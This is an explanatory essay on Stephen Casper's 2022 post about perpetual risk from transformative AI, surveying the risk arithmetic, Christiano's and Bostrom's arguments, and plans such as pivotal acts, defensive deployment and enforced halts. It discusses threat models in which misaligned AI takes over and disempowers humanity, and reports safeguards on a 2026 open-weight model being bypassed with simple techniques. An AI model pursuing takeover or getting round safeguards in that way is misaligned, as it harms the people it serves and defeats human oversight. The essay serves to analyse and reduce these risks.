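# Stephen Casper's "Avoiding perpetual risk from TAI" and plans that end the risk period

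## The argument before 2022 that surviving once is not enough

*Avoiding perpetual risk from TAI* is an essay that the AI researcher Stephen Casper posted in late 2022 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where people discuss the dangers of advanced AI. Casper supposed that the first very powerful AI systems do no great harm, and asked about the later ones that other people will build for other purposes. He answered that the period of danger has to end at some point, and that ending it takes more than building AI systems that do what their makers want. Much of this answer is older than the essay, with parts going back to Cold War arguments about nuclear weapons and others to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

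Transformative AI (TAI) is AI powerful enough to change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. In Casper's essay, it is also powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or operators intend. An existential risk is a risk of the kind of disaster Bostrom described in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), one that either kills off intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically curtails its potential. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) gives an example without extinction, in which a misaligned AI leaves people alive but takes over and disempowers them for good.

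The acute risk period is the stretch of years when the yearly chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe is unusually high. The philosopher Toby Ord described a broader version, covering all technologies, in the Future of Life Institute interview *The Precipice*. Humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries of natural hazards, so Ord puts the natural risk below roughly 1 in 1,000 per century. He thinks the risk humanity poses to itself has been substantially higher than that since the invention of nuclear weapons. Humanity faces perpetual risk if such a period never properly ends because the yearly chance of catastrophe never falls far enough to make long-run survival likely.

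### How yearly risks add up

Casper's essay contains no equations, but a little arithmetic makes its worry precise. Call the yearly risk *r*: the chance of an existential catastrophe in a given year, provided none has happened before. To survive *n* years, humanity has to get through every one of them, so the chance of surviving is a product:

(1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

Everything depends on how *r* changes over time. The figures below are illustrations, since nobody knows the real yearly risk.

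| Yearly risk | Survival after 100 years | Survival after 500 years | Survival in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 37% | under 1% | 0 |
| 0.1%, constant | 90% | 61% | 0 |
| 1% for ten years, then half as much in each new decade | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 95% | 93% | 0 |

Cutting a constant risk of catastrophe to a tenth would probably delay catastrophe by a long time, but it would still be almost certain to happen eventually. If the risk instead halves every decade, catastrophe may never happen, and nearly all the danger falls in the first few decades.

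When *r* is small, 1 − *r* is very close to e⁻ʳ, so the product is very close to *e* raised to minus the sum of all the yearly risks. If that sum grows without limit, the chance of survival goes to zero. If it stays finite, and no single year brings certain catastrophe, the chance of surviving indefinitely is positive. Statisticians who study lifespans use the same condition. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021) uses the term "cure fraction" for the share of a population that never suffers the event, which exists when the cumulative hazard stays finite.

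The last row of the table shows why a falling risk is not automatically enough. The annual risk falls towards zero, from 1% to a half, a third and then a quarter of 1%, but the sum of the risks still grows without limit. It grows so slowly, though, that the chance of surviving a million years is still about 87%. Even a constant risk can be small enough to add up to little. *What is existential security*, a commentary on Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), points out that a risk of 1 in 100 trillion a year would add up to only about 1% over a trillion years, by which time the last stars may have died. In practice, the total only needs to stay small for as long as humanity could otherwise last.

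In Ord's own example, a steady risk of 1% per century would give humanity another 100 centuries on average, which is 5% of the time it has already survived. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be a little over 90%. Ord describes humanity as having a "risk budget" for its whole future, which each generation has to use sparingly. He also thinks a steady decline may be easier than it sounds, because an institution that manages risk well this century will go on doing so in the next, and dangerous new technologies may stop appearing.

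*Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) uses the example of data copied across hard drives to show how risk could keep falling without heroic effort. If each drive has a 50% chance of failing in any year, and the owner starts with one drive, replaces any that fail and adds one more each year, the data has about a 29% chance of lasting for ever, even though no drive is any better than the first. But this works only if the drives fail independently. If there is any constant yearly chance, however small, of an event that destroys all of them together, the chance of lasting for ever drops back to zero. Similarly, backups and scattered settlements protect a civilisation only against disasters that cannot reach all of them.

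Martin Hellman, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, made the constant-risk argument about nuclear deterrence in the 1980s. In *Nuclear War*, he compared deterrence to Russian roulette. A player with a 600-chambered revolver can expect to live a hundred times as long as one with six chambers, but will still eventually die if he never stops playing. Hellman concluded that freezing or halving the arsenals would only postpone the war, and that even abolishing them would leave the knowledge of how to build new ones.

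Joseph Nye, the political scientist, objected to this style of reasoning in The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022). He argued that human decisions, unlike coin flips, aren't independent, and that the chance of nuclear war was lower in 1963 because it had been so high during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. This is a good objection to assuming a constant yearly risk, but not to multiplying the yearly chances of survival, because each year's risk is already conditional on what came before. Nye's example also shows a way for the risk to fall, which is that near-disasters frighten people into being careful. He cites a calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb: if the yearly chance of nuclear war is 1% now and falls by a fifth each year, the chance for all time is only 5%.

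Another reason not to read the zeros in the table as forecasts is that they assume the rate is known. A person who gives even odds to a constant 1% risk and to no risk at all should put long-run survival at 50%. The arithmetic gives a requirement that any safe future has to meet, but not the probability that people will meet it.

### Bostrom's two end states

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes what meeting the requirement might look like. It considers a civilisation that is a singleton, Bostrom's word for a world order with only one independent agent at the highest level, and that is wise in the narrow sense of being patient and alert to existential risks. If its capabilities are very low, say because too few people are left, it soon dies out. If they are a little higher, the outcome depends on luck. Above a certain level, it will almost certainly keep gaining capability until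 it reaches some extremely high level and spreads through much of the reachable universe.

Bostrom called extinction and very high capability attractors, meaning states that a civilisation falls into and then stays in. This is obvious for extinction but an unusual claim about high capability, since it implies that safety sustains itself past a certain point. Bostrom named this point the "wise-singleton sustainability threshold". *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, summarises it as the set of capabilities with which a wise singleton could take over much of the accessible universe. Bostrom thought the threshold was low and that humanity falls short only because it is neither wise nor a singleton. Its present technology would be enough if it could put off the dangerous inventions until it had become better at making decisions together.

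Casper started with the idea that if high capability is an attractor, getting AI right once might be the last great problem, since aligned AI could handle whatever came next. Casper thought this was possible but that many other things would also have to go right, and listed five requirements.

The picture does leave room for that doubt, because it describes a civilisation with no intelligent opponents. A world in which several companies or governments each control powerful AI doesn't fit that description. Aligning the first system does not by itself make anyone a singleton, or a wise one. High capability also doesn't guarantee a good future, since a safe and powerful civilisation could still be a mediocre place to live. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* challenges a related assumption, which it calls "Dichotomy", that the future will almost certainly be either close to worthless or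 worth some specific, very high amount.

### Christiano on delaying the inevitable

In *Handling destructive technology* (November 2016), Christiano considered a world that has solved alignment but nothing else. He granted that solving alignment, which he then called "AI control", was just "delaying the inevitable" when it came to the need for global coordination, but he thought it was still worth doing.

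The argument that solving alignment only delays catastrophe considers two cases. If, before dangerous AI arrives, humanity has institutions that stop anyone from using a technology that would destroy everyone, then solving alignment in advance hardly matters, because nobody will get to build the unsafe system. If humanity never develops such institutions, some later technology will cause the catastrophe even if alignment is solved. One reader objected that institutions able to restrain people might fail against something far more capable than people. Christiano replied that fully effective institutions would stop anyone from reaching the stage of building such a thing. Society would then be safe even if switching on a superhuman AI destroyed the world at once. This is a very demanding standard, and it relies entirely on prevention.

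Alignment is still worth working on because the delay gives people time to coordinate, and they may use it. In an exchange with a critic, Christiano described this with what he called a very crude model. Let P1 be the chance that humanity coordinates before the arrival of AI that would be catastrophic without alignment, and let P2 be the chance that it coordinates before the next hazard after that. Without a solution to alignment, humanity survives with probability P1. With a solution and no later hazard, it survives for certain, so the solution raises the chance of survival by 1 − P1. If there is a later hazard, humanity survives with probability P2, so the solution raises the chance by P2 − P1.

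With illustrative values of P1 = 0.2 and P2 = 0.6, solving alignment is worth 0.8 if AI is the last hazard and 0.4 if it isn't. Christiano claimed that later hazards cut the value by at most half, as they do in this example. His claim means that if humanity has failed to coordinate before AI, it has at least an even chance of coordinating between AI and the next catastrophe.

The critic thought one-half was far too high. On the critic's reading, Christiano had argued only that AI could help coordination as much as it helps people create destructive technology, and an even chance doesn't follow from that. This seems right, because equal help wouldn't change which of the two is ahead, and nobody had shown that they were even to begin with. If the chance is one in ten, P2 drops to 0.28 and solving alignment raises the probability that humanity survives by 0.08, a tenth of what it would add if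 AI were the last hazard. Eight percentage points is still an enormous gain, so alignment is still worth working on, but it becomes much harder to argue that it should get nearly all the effort.

The critic also doubted that all later hazards are alike. Both aligned and misaligned AI systems would mostly have reason to stop anyone from wrecking the world with a new weapon. But aligned systems might have to wait for slow humans to settle a hard philosophical question, such as how an AI can safely improve itself. Misaligned systems would have no reason to wait and could use the time to get ahead, so coordination might be harder after AI than before it.

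In the model, coordination is also permanent once humanity achieves it. If coordination can break down, P2 overstates the chance of survival, and the sum of yearly risks starts to grow again.

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano later made a similar point about repeated losses. He guessed that the possibility of failing to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, and added that humanity cannot take many losses of that size. Five losses of 20% would leave about a third of the original value, and ten would leave about a ninth.

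### The "singleton-lite"

One reader of the 2016 essay thought that controlling technology tightly enough to put the house in order was basically impossible unless AI did extremely intrusive work everywhere. Christiano disagreed and sketched a "singleton-lite", a world like the present one except that a single agency has exclusive access to all technology invented after 1950. He compared it to a modern state's effective monopoly on violence.

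The agency would exercise control through the supply chain. It would hold all the powerful computers, so nobody else could run a dangerous AI. It would also control semiconductor production, so nobody else could build such computers, and advanced manufacturing and chemical synthesis, so nobody else could build a semiconductor plant. The agency would have to guard factories and data centres and stop criminals from setting up a parallel industry. Because a parallel industry takes many people, Christiano thought the agency would need to watch only groups of hundreds working together, which police forces already do. He preferred this to letting everyone own powerful computers under surveillance tight enough to prevent misuse.

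Several readers were appalled, and one preferred destruction by AI. Others called the agency a global dictatorship and asked who could remove it from power, or what could counterbalance it once it alone had advanced technology. Christiano answered that he had said people could imagine such an agency, not that they should create one, and that a democracy can pass and enforce laws without becoming a dictatorship. The 1950 date was also an analogy, and a real agency might control only technology invented after, say, 2040.

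Those answers address the word "dictatorship" better than the question of removal. Bostrom had noted in 2009 that a singleton could end wars and arms races but would have no outside competitor to force it to reform, and that new means of surveillance might protect it from revolt. An agency strong enough to end the risk period could also make its own mistakes permanent, and such a mistake can itself count as an existential catastrophe.

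The readers also argued over nuclear weapons, the closest real example. Supporters of the idea said that states already restrict nuclear technology without violating basic liberties. An opponent pointed out that North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, and a supporter conceded that controls had stopped most actors but not all. Stopping most actors may be enough for a weapon that its owners can be deterred from using, but it is not enough for a technology with which one reckless group could end everything, because each group that evades the controls adds to the yearly risk.

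Christiano thought powerful AI would make such an agency much easier to run. But he doubted that anyone could keep even a singleton-lite stable without significant progress on alignment, so people might need aligned AI to achieve the coordination that alignment was supposed to give them time for.

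## Casper's post of late 2022 and the replies to it

Christiano's agency is one proposal for who might control dangerous technology. Six years later, in late 2022, Casper asked what would have to be true of anyone in that position. The author is Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, and not Adam Jermyn, another AI safety researcher who was posting on the same forum at the time. His thesis is that only the right kind of control over TAI can end the acute risk period, and that setting up such control will be very hard and largely a problem of governance. He took this as a reason for people in AI safety to work on more than alignment. (He later came to see AI safety as a struggle without an end.)

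Casper calls whoever controls TAI the "TAI regime". It can consist of human institutions, AI institutions or both. A single company would count as well as a government, and so would thousands of unconnected people who each had a dangerous model on their own computers. Once TAI exists there is always a TAI regime, and what matters is whether it is safe.

### The five requirements

Exclusivity means keeping out anyone who would cause havoc with TAI. Casper thinks such people will almost certainly exist, as they do for nuclear weapons. The first developers may gain a large advantage, and some industries, such as search engines, are very hard for newcomers to enter. But in AI, rival groups often reach the same result at about the same time. His evidence was that five image and video generators appeared between April and November 2022: OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen, Midjourney, Meta's Make-A-Video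 and eDiff-I. (He credits eDiff-I to IBM, but Nvidia made it.) The list omits probably the best example from those months, Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download from August. Google described Imagen in a paper and kept the model to itself, but this did not stop other people from building their own.

A leader who wants to keep rivals out may also have no legal way to do it. Espionage is illegal, antitrust law may forbid crushing a competitor, and a rival in another country is especially hard to stop. If several actors share control, each would rather leave the work of keeping newcomers out to the others.

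Benevolence means that the regime tries to bring about a good and stable future instead of pursuing evil or short-sighted goals. Casper calls the idea that great power might make people more altruistic a "tenuous hope at best". He cites the fossil fuel industry as evidence that some company will do whatever is profitable, even when it endangers the planet, and adds that most billionaires don't put the good of the world first, though they already have more than they could need. He also mentions the alignment tax, the extra burden of making an AI system safe. Developers who accept it may lose to developers who don't. This is the strongest reason to doubt that the regime would be benevolent, because it applies even if most developers mean well.

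Stability means that nobody overthrows the regime and that it doesn't decay into something worse. Casper thinks a constitution with checks and balances is probably necessary but not enough, because most governments and big companies develop some corruption, and control over much of the world would strongly tempt insiders to seize power. He cites the Republic of Venice as the longest continuous government in history, at 1,100 years, and notes that it changed a great deal in that time. Those years are counted from the traditional date of the first doge, 697, to Napoleon's conquest in 1797. A regime with a 1-in-1,100 chance of falling each year would have about a 1-in-9,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years.

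But Venice may be a poor guide to a regime that runs partly on AI. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) list foreign intervention, ageing and death among the past sources of instability. AI systems need not age, and a regime without rivals would not face foreign intervention. Such a regime could last far longer than any human government has, which would be good only if it were benevolent.

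Casper says little about alignment except that both halves of the problem, outer and inner alignment, are hard. Outer alignment means giving an AI system an objective that captures what its developers want, and inner alignment means getting the trained system to pursue that objective. He hopes that containment, off-switches and corrigibility (a system's tendency to let people correct it or shut it down) can limit the harm from failures.

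Resilience is the ability to respond to disasters and survive them. It is hard because it involves so many different things, including politics, logistics, biosecurity and cybersecurity. Casper lists only the other four requirements in his summary, but in the body he writes that five things "need to be true" and then describes resilience as "really nice to have". One commenter wrote of "those four requirements", so Casper may have added the fifth after posting. The looser wording fits, because resilience can partly make up for failures to meet the other requirements. For example, a few lapses in exclusivity matter less if the world can survive a few disasters.

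### How long a leader can keep others out

Of the five, exclusivity is most closely connected to the arithmetic of repeated risk, because each additional group that builds TAI is another chance for something to go wrong. Suppose that 50 projects each carry an independent 2% risk of disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. With five projects, it would be about 10%.

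In March 2023 another forum user applied Casper's framing to estimate the risks. The user split the risk of one project directly causing doom into four steps and estimated the chance of each for the first such project, assuming the earlier steps had happened: 35% that its AI would have goals that gave it a reason to take over, 25% that its developers would fail to align it, 75% that people would let it reach real-world resources, and 80% that it would be powerful enough to succeed. These multiply to about 5%. The user's estimate for all projects over time was about 25%.

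If each project independently carried the same risk as the first, five or six projects would bring the total to 25%, and the user expected a very large number of projects. So the estimate depends on later projects being much safer than the first, or on projects tending to succeed or fail together. The user expected later projects to be much safer because developers would get better at alignment and monitoring through practice and with help from aligned AI. The user also expected the outcomes to be highly correlated.

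Exclusivity helps less when projects' failures are correlated. If every project used the same alignment method, and it either worked for all of them or failed for all of them, 50 projects would be hardly more dangerous than five. Keeping newcomers out helps most when they would fail for reasons of their own, for example because they are careless or want to do harm, and those are the people Casper wanted to exclude.

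Four years later, open-weight models offer much better evidence than image generators of how quickly others catch up. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, so its developer cannot take it back from a malicious user. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, reports that as of 3 December 2026 the best of these, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November. It had been 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, two earlier open-weight releases, so there is no sign that the gap is widening. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported average lags of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

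The lag is longer for hacking, which is closer to the abilities Casper worried about. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch, October 2026) compared models on an index of cyber ability and found the best open-weight one, GLM-5.3, level with closed models from six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute tested two slightly older open-weight models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found lags of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

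Anthropic tried something like exclusivity in 2026. It gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that the Chinese company Zhipu AI had released a model with strong abilities of the same kind. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, so they have an interest in making Zhipu's safeguards look bad, but Barry's independent comparison gives a similar delay between the two models.

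These figures support Casper's doubts about exclusivity, though they don't measure the lead that the first developer of TAI would have. Raschka compared open-weight models only with closed models that the public could use, and a company that kept its best system secret would be further ahead than the figures show. A three-month lead would also matter more if AI progress sped up. Still, withholding a model seems to keep it exclusive for months rather than years. To stay exclusive for longer, a regime would have to stop other people from training or running dangerous models, which is much harder than not publishing its own.

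### Whether the requirements can hold together

Casper gives no probabilities for the requirements. A list like this can be discouraging even when every item on it is likely. For example, if each of the four requirements in his summary had a 70% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all four hold would be only 24%.

The four requirements are probably not independent. A careful and competent regime is more likely to meet all of them, and a world that lets reckless developers in will probably also contain some badly aligned AI. If each requirement had a 70% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four could be anywhere from zero, if they conflicted badly enough, to 70%, if they always held or failed together. A longer list doesn't necessarily have a lower chance, since ten requirements at 99% each would all hold about 90% of the time if they were independent.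 The requirements are also partly matters of degree. Casper claims that perpetual risk becomes substantially more likely to the extent that any of them fails, not that one lapse makes it certain.

Exclusivity and benevolence are the pair most likely to conflict. A small group with a large lead can most easily keep others out, but few people around it could make it behave well. There is also reason to doubt the benevolence of a developer willing to spy on rivals or break antitrust law to keep them out. Casper's point about power grabs applies most strongly where power is most concentrated.

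His definition only requires the regime to exclude people who would cause havoc, so the regime could in principle be very large. For example, a group of democracies could jointly control the supply of advanced chips and watch one another. But the members would have to agree on who counts as dangerous and who pays for enforcement, and he lists these coordination problems as obstacles to exclusivity.

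Benevolence also differs from the other four requirements in that they are good only if it holds. A tyranny that had no rivals, never fell, controlled obedient AI and could survive any disaster would meet those four perfectly and still be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. A bad regime is worse if it is durable, so it is a mistake to treat progress on any four of the five requirements as most of the way to safety.

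### Three types of work

Casper sorted the work of AI safety into three types and matched each to the requirements it serves.

| Type of work | Examples | Requirements it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Making safer AI easier to build | Alignment research, healthy norms among developers | Alignment |
| Making less safe AI harder to build | Regulators, audits of companies and models, limits on the hardware supply, avoiding arms races | Exclusivity, benevolence |
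| Responding to problems as they arise | Rapid detection of dangerous projects, emergency shutdown of the internet or global finance, cybersecurity | Stability, resilience |

Casper concluded that the second and third types may matter at least as much as the first. Alignment research addresses only one requirement, and he thought it attracted so many people partly because its problems are the most interesting. He was working on alignment himself and wondered in the post whether he should switch.

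The case for the third type depends on there being time to act between the creation of a dangerous AI and extinction. Casper thought there might be a decent amount, especially if extinction came through a series of destabilising events. People, companies and countries find it hard to gain influence over the whole world, and he expected AI systems to face some of the same obstacles. This is plausible for systems about as capable as a large organisation, but much less so for systems far more capable than any organisation, because some of those obstacles, such as laws and wary opponents, work mainly between parties of similar strength.

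The matching is also imprecise in places. Audits and regulators can stop a company from doing harm, but they don't give it good goals, so the second type of work supports benevolence only indirectly. Stability depends heavily on constitutions and honest institutions, as Casper notes in the post. Yet he put building healthy institutions in a possible fourth category, which he called "meta work" and set aside as not direct, even though two of his requirements seem to need it more than they need anything in the table.

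The fact that all the requirements are necessary doesn't show where more effort would do the most good. If the chance of meeting them all is the product of their individual chances, a given increase helps most when it goes to the lowest one. Suppose that alignment has a 90% chance of success, exclusivity 30%, and benevolence and stability 70% each. Ten more percentage points for exclusivity would raise the chance of getting all four by about 4.4 points, while ten more for alignment would raise it by about 1.5. If alignment had the 30% chance and exclusivity the 90%, these gains would be reversed. So Casper's conclusion depends on the governance requirements being less likely to be met than alignment, or easier to make progress on. He did say that the second and third types were relatively neglected, and neglected problems often have easy improvements left, but he didn't try to show that these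 do.

### The replies

The post drew three comments, and Casper answered all of them. One commenter suggested reversing the requirements, so that the AI would be correctable by the people it harms, serve humans, keep up with a changing world and survive small mistakes. Casper replied that these weren't opposites of his requirements, and that they described a single AI system while he was writing about the regime that controls it. He was right about that, although the last proposal, a set-up that fails gracefully, is close to what he meant by resilience.

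Another commenter thought that solving alignment might also secure benevolence. The commenter compared the relationship between powerful AI and humans to the one between humans and animals, where laws and contracts don't protect the weaker side and almost everything depends on what the stronger side wants. The commenter reasoned that a method that made a vastly stronger party care about a weaker one should also work in easier cases, such as getting states to serve their citizens.

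Casper granted that lowering the alignment tax would help benevolent developers compete. But he pointed out that a terrorist with a powerful AI system well aligned to the terrorist's goals would be "very bad". If alignment means that a system pursues its operator's goals, this objection is decisive. The commenter meant something broader, closer to AI that cares about everyone. Such a system might refuse to help the terrorist, but somebody would still have to stop the terrorist from getting a system that wouldn't refuse. Fasano and colleagues easily got past GLM-5.3's safeguards, which suggests that this can't be left to the developers. It is also impossible to train a government or a company's founders the way developers train a model.

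In the most important reply, Christiano doubted that this was an "AI governance" problem. If future technologies make irreversible destruction increasingly easy, he wrote, the problem is how to govern the world, and AI is only one case of it. The solution might not involve AI, access to TAI might not be the main source of political power, and a community focused on AI might not be the right one to tackle the problem. He also didn't think TAI was automatically a catastrophic risk, and he repeated his 2016 view that solving alignment would give the world an unknown amount of time for political change before the next danger.

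Casper answered that many of the measures he had listed, such as audits of models and controls on hardware, were specific to AI and somewhat neglected. He declined to say whether avoiding perpetual risk was mostly a problem of AI governance or of governance in general. This was a retreat from his summary, which had said that it would "largely be an AI governance problem". He didn't address Christiano's point about time, which is the more serious challenge to his conclusion. If aligned AI reliably allows decades of political change, alignment research helps meet the other requirements too, and the table above understates its value.

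How much time it gains depends on the next danger. If the danger is a reckless group training its own TAI, it could arrive within months of the first safe system, as the open-weight figures suggest, and AI-specific controls are the obvious way to delay it. If the danger is a weapon that can be made without advanced AI, limits on chips and audits of models will not stop it, so the general institutions that Christiano had in mind will have to.

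## Plans that would end the risk period, 2022 to 2026

Casper's five requirements describe a world in which the danger has passed, but he offered no plan for getting there. Among people who did, some wanted the first group with a powerful aligned AI to use it in a single decisive act to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Others hoped to defend the world so well that a dangerous AI could do little damage. A third group wanted governments to halt the riskiest work until somebody knew how to do it safely.

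### A single decisive act

*Pivotal act*, an entry on the alignment theory website Arbital, defines a pivotal act as one that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the term more narrowly in *AGI ruin* (2022) to mean a single very large task, done with an AI, that prevents anyone else from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at all kinds of thinking.

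Yudkowsky expected that two years after the first group became able to destroy the world with AI, five others would be able to as well, because the chips that train AI are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. Even if all the big developers held back, weaker groups would get there later. A safe but weak AI wouldn't help, because it wouldn't stop the next group. He concluded that the leader would have to do something drastic while it had few rivals. His usual example was burning all the GPUs, the processors that most AI runs on. He didn't advocate this, and offered it as a slight overestimate of how much power the real task would take.

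He also argued that no "pivotal weak act" exists, because an AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to stop everyone else, and if people could stop everyone else without a powerful AI, they could do it today. This argument is persuasive about one group acting against an unwilling world, but less so if other people might come to want the same thing.

A pivotal act swaps a long series of yearly risks for one large risk. Yudkowsky said he would accept an AI that could carry out such an act with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Trading many small risks for a large one can improve the odds of long-term survival. Suppose an act has a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and otherwise removes all later risk. Compared with a constant risk of 2% a year, it gives a better chance of surviving any period longer than about 34 years.

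Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, wrote in the comments on *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (2022) that a pivotal act fails if it "merely delays doom". Factories could replace burnt GPUs, so someone would have to keep stopping the factories. A pivotal act would probably have to create something like the agency that Christiano imagined, and the danger would return if that agency stopped doing its job.

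The AI researcher Andrew Critch objected in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that even planning such an act does harm. A company that means to shut down its competitors by hacking, sabotage or threats has to hire people who are comfortable with that, and other institutions won't want to work with it. Departing employees talk about the plan, and rivals who learn of it fear for their own safety and race to build AGI first. Critch agreed that some project would eventually build an unsafe AGI if the world let them all continue, but he denied that the first developer had to stop the others by itself. Well before building AGI, that developer would probably have other alarming capabilities to show to neutral outsiders, who could then help to regulate the technology.

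Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch proposed that many institutions share the work. His example was an "AI immune system", which combined a far more secure internet with a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to shut down hardware running rogue AI. One company imposing this on the world would be a pivotal act. Critch thought it would be safer and easier for several states and companies to each set up part of it, which he called a pivotal process.

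Yudkowsky replied by asking who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to a country that refused. He thought the proposal sounded less frightening than burning GPUs only because it was vaguer. His criticism of the example is good, but it doesn't answer the point about intentions. Rivals have less reason to race against a plan that their own governments helped make, even if it uses the same devices.

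Bensinger replied that extra steps and participants would slow down the most careful developers, who would already be slower than the careless ones. He expected that once any group worked out how to build AGI, an AGI would destroy the world within a few years unless something stopped it first.

The dispute is largely about whether anyone can persuade outsiders in time. One commenter told Critch that saying a job belongs to the United Nations is of little use if you can't make the United Nations care. Events in 2026 partly support Critch. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. Officials acted once they saw what the models could do, and no company had to attack another. But delaying releases by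 companies in one country is far easier than stopping dangerous development everywhere.

Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, addressed a different objection, that a few people should not have so much control over the future. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), he agreed that they shouldn't. He would have preferred a competent worldwide collaboration, but since there wasn't one, he thought the job of ending the acute risk period would fall to whoever was in a position to do it. He argued that they should do that first and make no lasting decisions about the future until the period is over, when humanity can take its time. Bensinger compared them to firefighters, who don't hold a vote before putting out a fire.

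Unlike firefighters, who go home after the fire, a group that has to stop AGI from spreading can't stand down, and nothing in the plan forces it to give up power. Soares's main reassurance was that anyone sane and competent enough to end the danger would probably also want to hand the big decisions to others. That may well be true of the researchers he knew, but it is less reassuring about the company's owners or a government that takes over the project at the last moment.

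The philosopher William MacAskill uses the word "viatopia" for a goal much like Soares's, a safe intermediate state that leaves the long-term future open. People could agree to aim for it without agreeing on what the best society would be. Any of the plans here might be a way of reaching it.

### Staying ahead with defence

Defensive deployment means using safer AI systems to protect the world from dangerous ones. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote about it in *Racing through a minefield* (December 2022). He described a "deployment problem", in which a careful developer that deploys powerful AI too soon may cause a catastrophe, but one that waits too long may let a careless rival cause it. He proposed that careful developers deploy AI quickly once it is safe, and use it to make careless rivals less dangerous. He also called for alignment research,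 monitoring and efforts to avoid races.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a broader proposal called "d/acc" (defensive acceleration) in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wanted people to speed up the development of technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as secure software and protection against pandemics, and preferred those that don't put a central authority in charge.

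Suppose reckless or malicious groups make *n* attempts a year at something that could end civilisation, and each attempt has probability *q* of getting past the world's defences. If the attempts are independent, the yearly risk that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, or roughly n × q when n × q is small. Ten attempts with a 0.1% chance each give a yearly risk of about 1%.

Now suppose that AI gets cheaper and the number of attempts doubles every decade. If defenders halve *q* every decade, they only keep pace with attackers. The yearly risk stays at 1%, so the world remains in perpetual risk, and its chance of surviving a century is 37%. If defenders instead cut *q* to a quarter every decade, the yearly risk halves every decade, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 82%.

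Exclusivity matters less under this plan, because a careless group with a powerful AI isn't a disaster if stronger systems can contain it. One of Bensinger's critics in 2022 expected governments and companies to keep a large lead over individuals, which would let them deny resources to a dangerous AI and expose its plans after somebody had built it. But careful developers still have to stay ahead of reckless ones.

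Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start of about five months over attackers. Such a lead is useful only if software owners use the time to fix the holes that defenders find.

The most serious difficulty is that some attacks may cost much less than any defence. In the MIRI report *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) were pessimistic about Buterin's approach for this reason, and gave biological weapons as an example. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty proposal first published that November, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues added that attackers may have the advantage for a period even where defence wins in the end. They thought it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology would be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against. Nobody can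 know that, but the worry is reasonable even without such confidence. If ten dangerous technologies appear and each independently has a 90% chance of being defensible, the chance that all ten are defensible is only 35%.

One possible reply is deterrence, in which the owner of the strongest AI could shut down any system that tried to harm many people. A commenter on Critch's first post suggested this, but conceded that attack often has the advantage and that a careful project might lose its lead because being careful takes time. Buterin's own reply, in *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025), was to suggest that the world should be able to cut its available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical time if weaker measures weren't enough.

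It would also be hard to tell when defences had ended the risk. A world with a 1% yearly risk has a 90% chance of surviving a decade, so surviving one is very weak evidence of safety. Someone who at first thought a 1% yearly risk and no risk equally likely would be only 53% confident after that decade that there was no risk. Testing the defences against simulated attacks would give stronger evidence, but only about the kinds of attack that somebody had thought of.

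### An enforced halt or slowdown

In October 2022, Bensinger listed a permanent global ban, enforced with existing technology, as one way to stop AGI from spreading, but said it seemed impossible to him. In May 2025, Barnett and Scher called a global halt the most credible path to avoiding human extinction. They didn't think governments were ready for one, so they mainly asked for an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI work everywhere if governments decided to. A halt might start as an emergency response, continue as a pause of months or years, and become a moratorium lasting decades.

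They preferred this to a project in which the US government would race to control AI development worldwide, which would closely resemble a pivotal act by a state. They thought the project risked war, misaligned AI and authoritarian rule.

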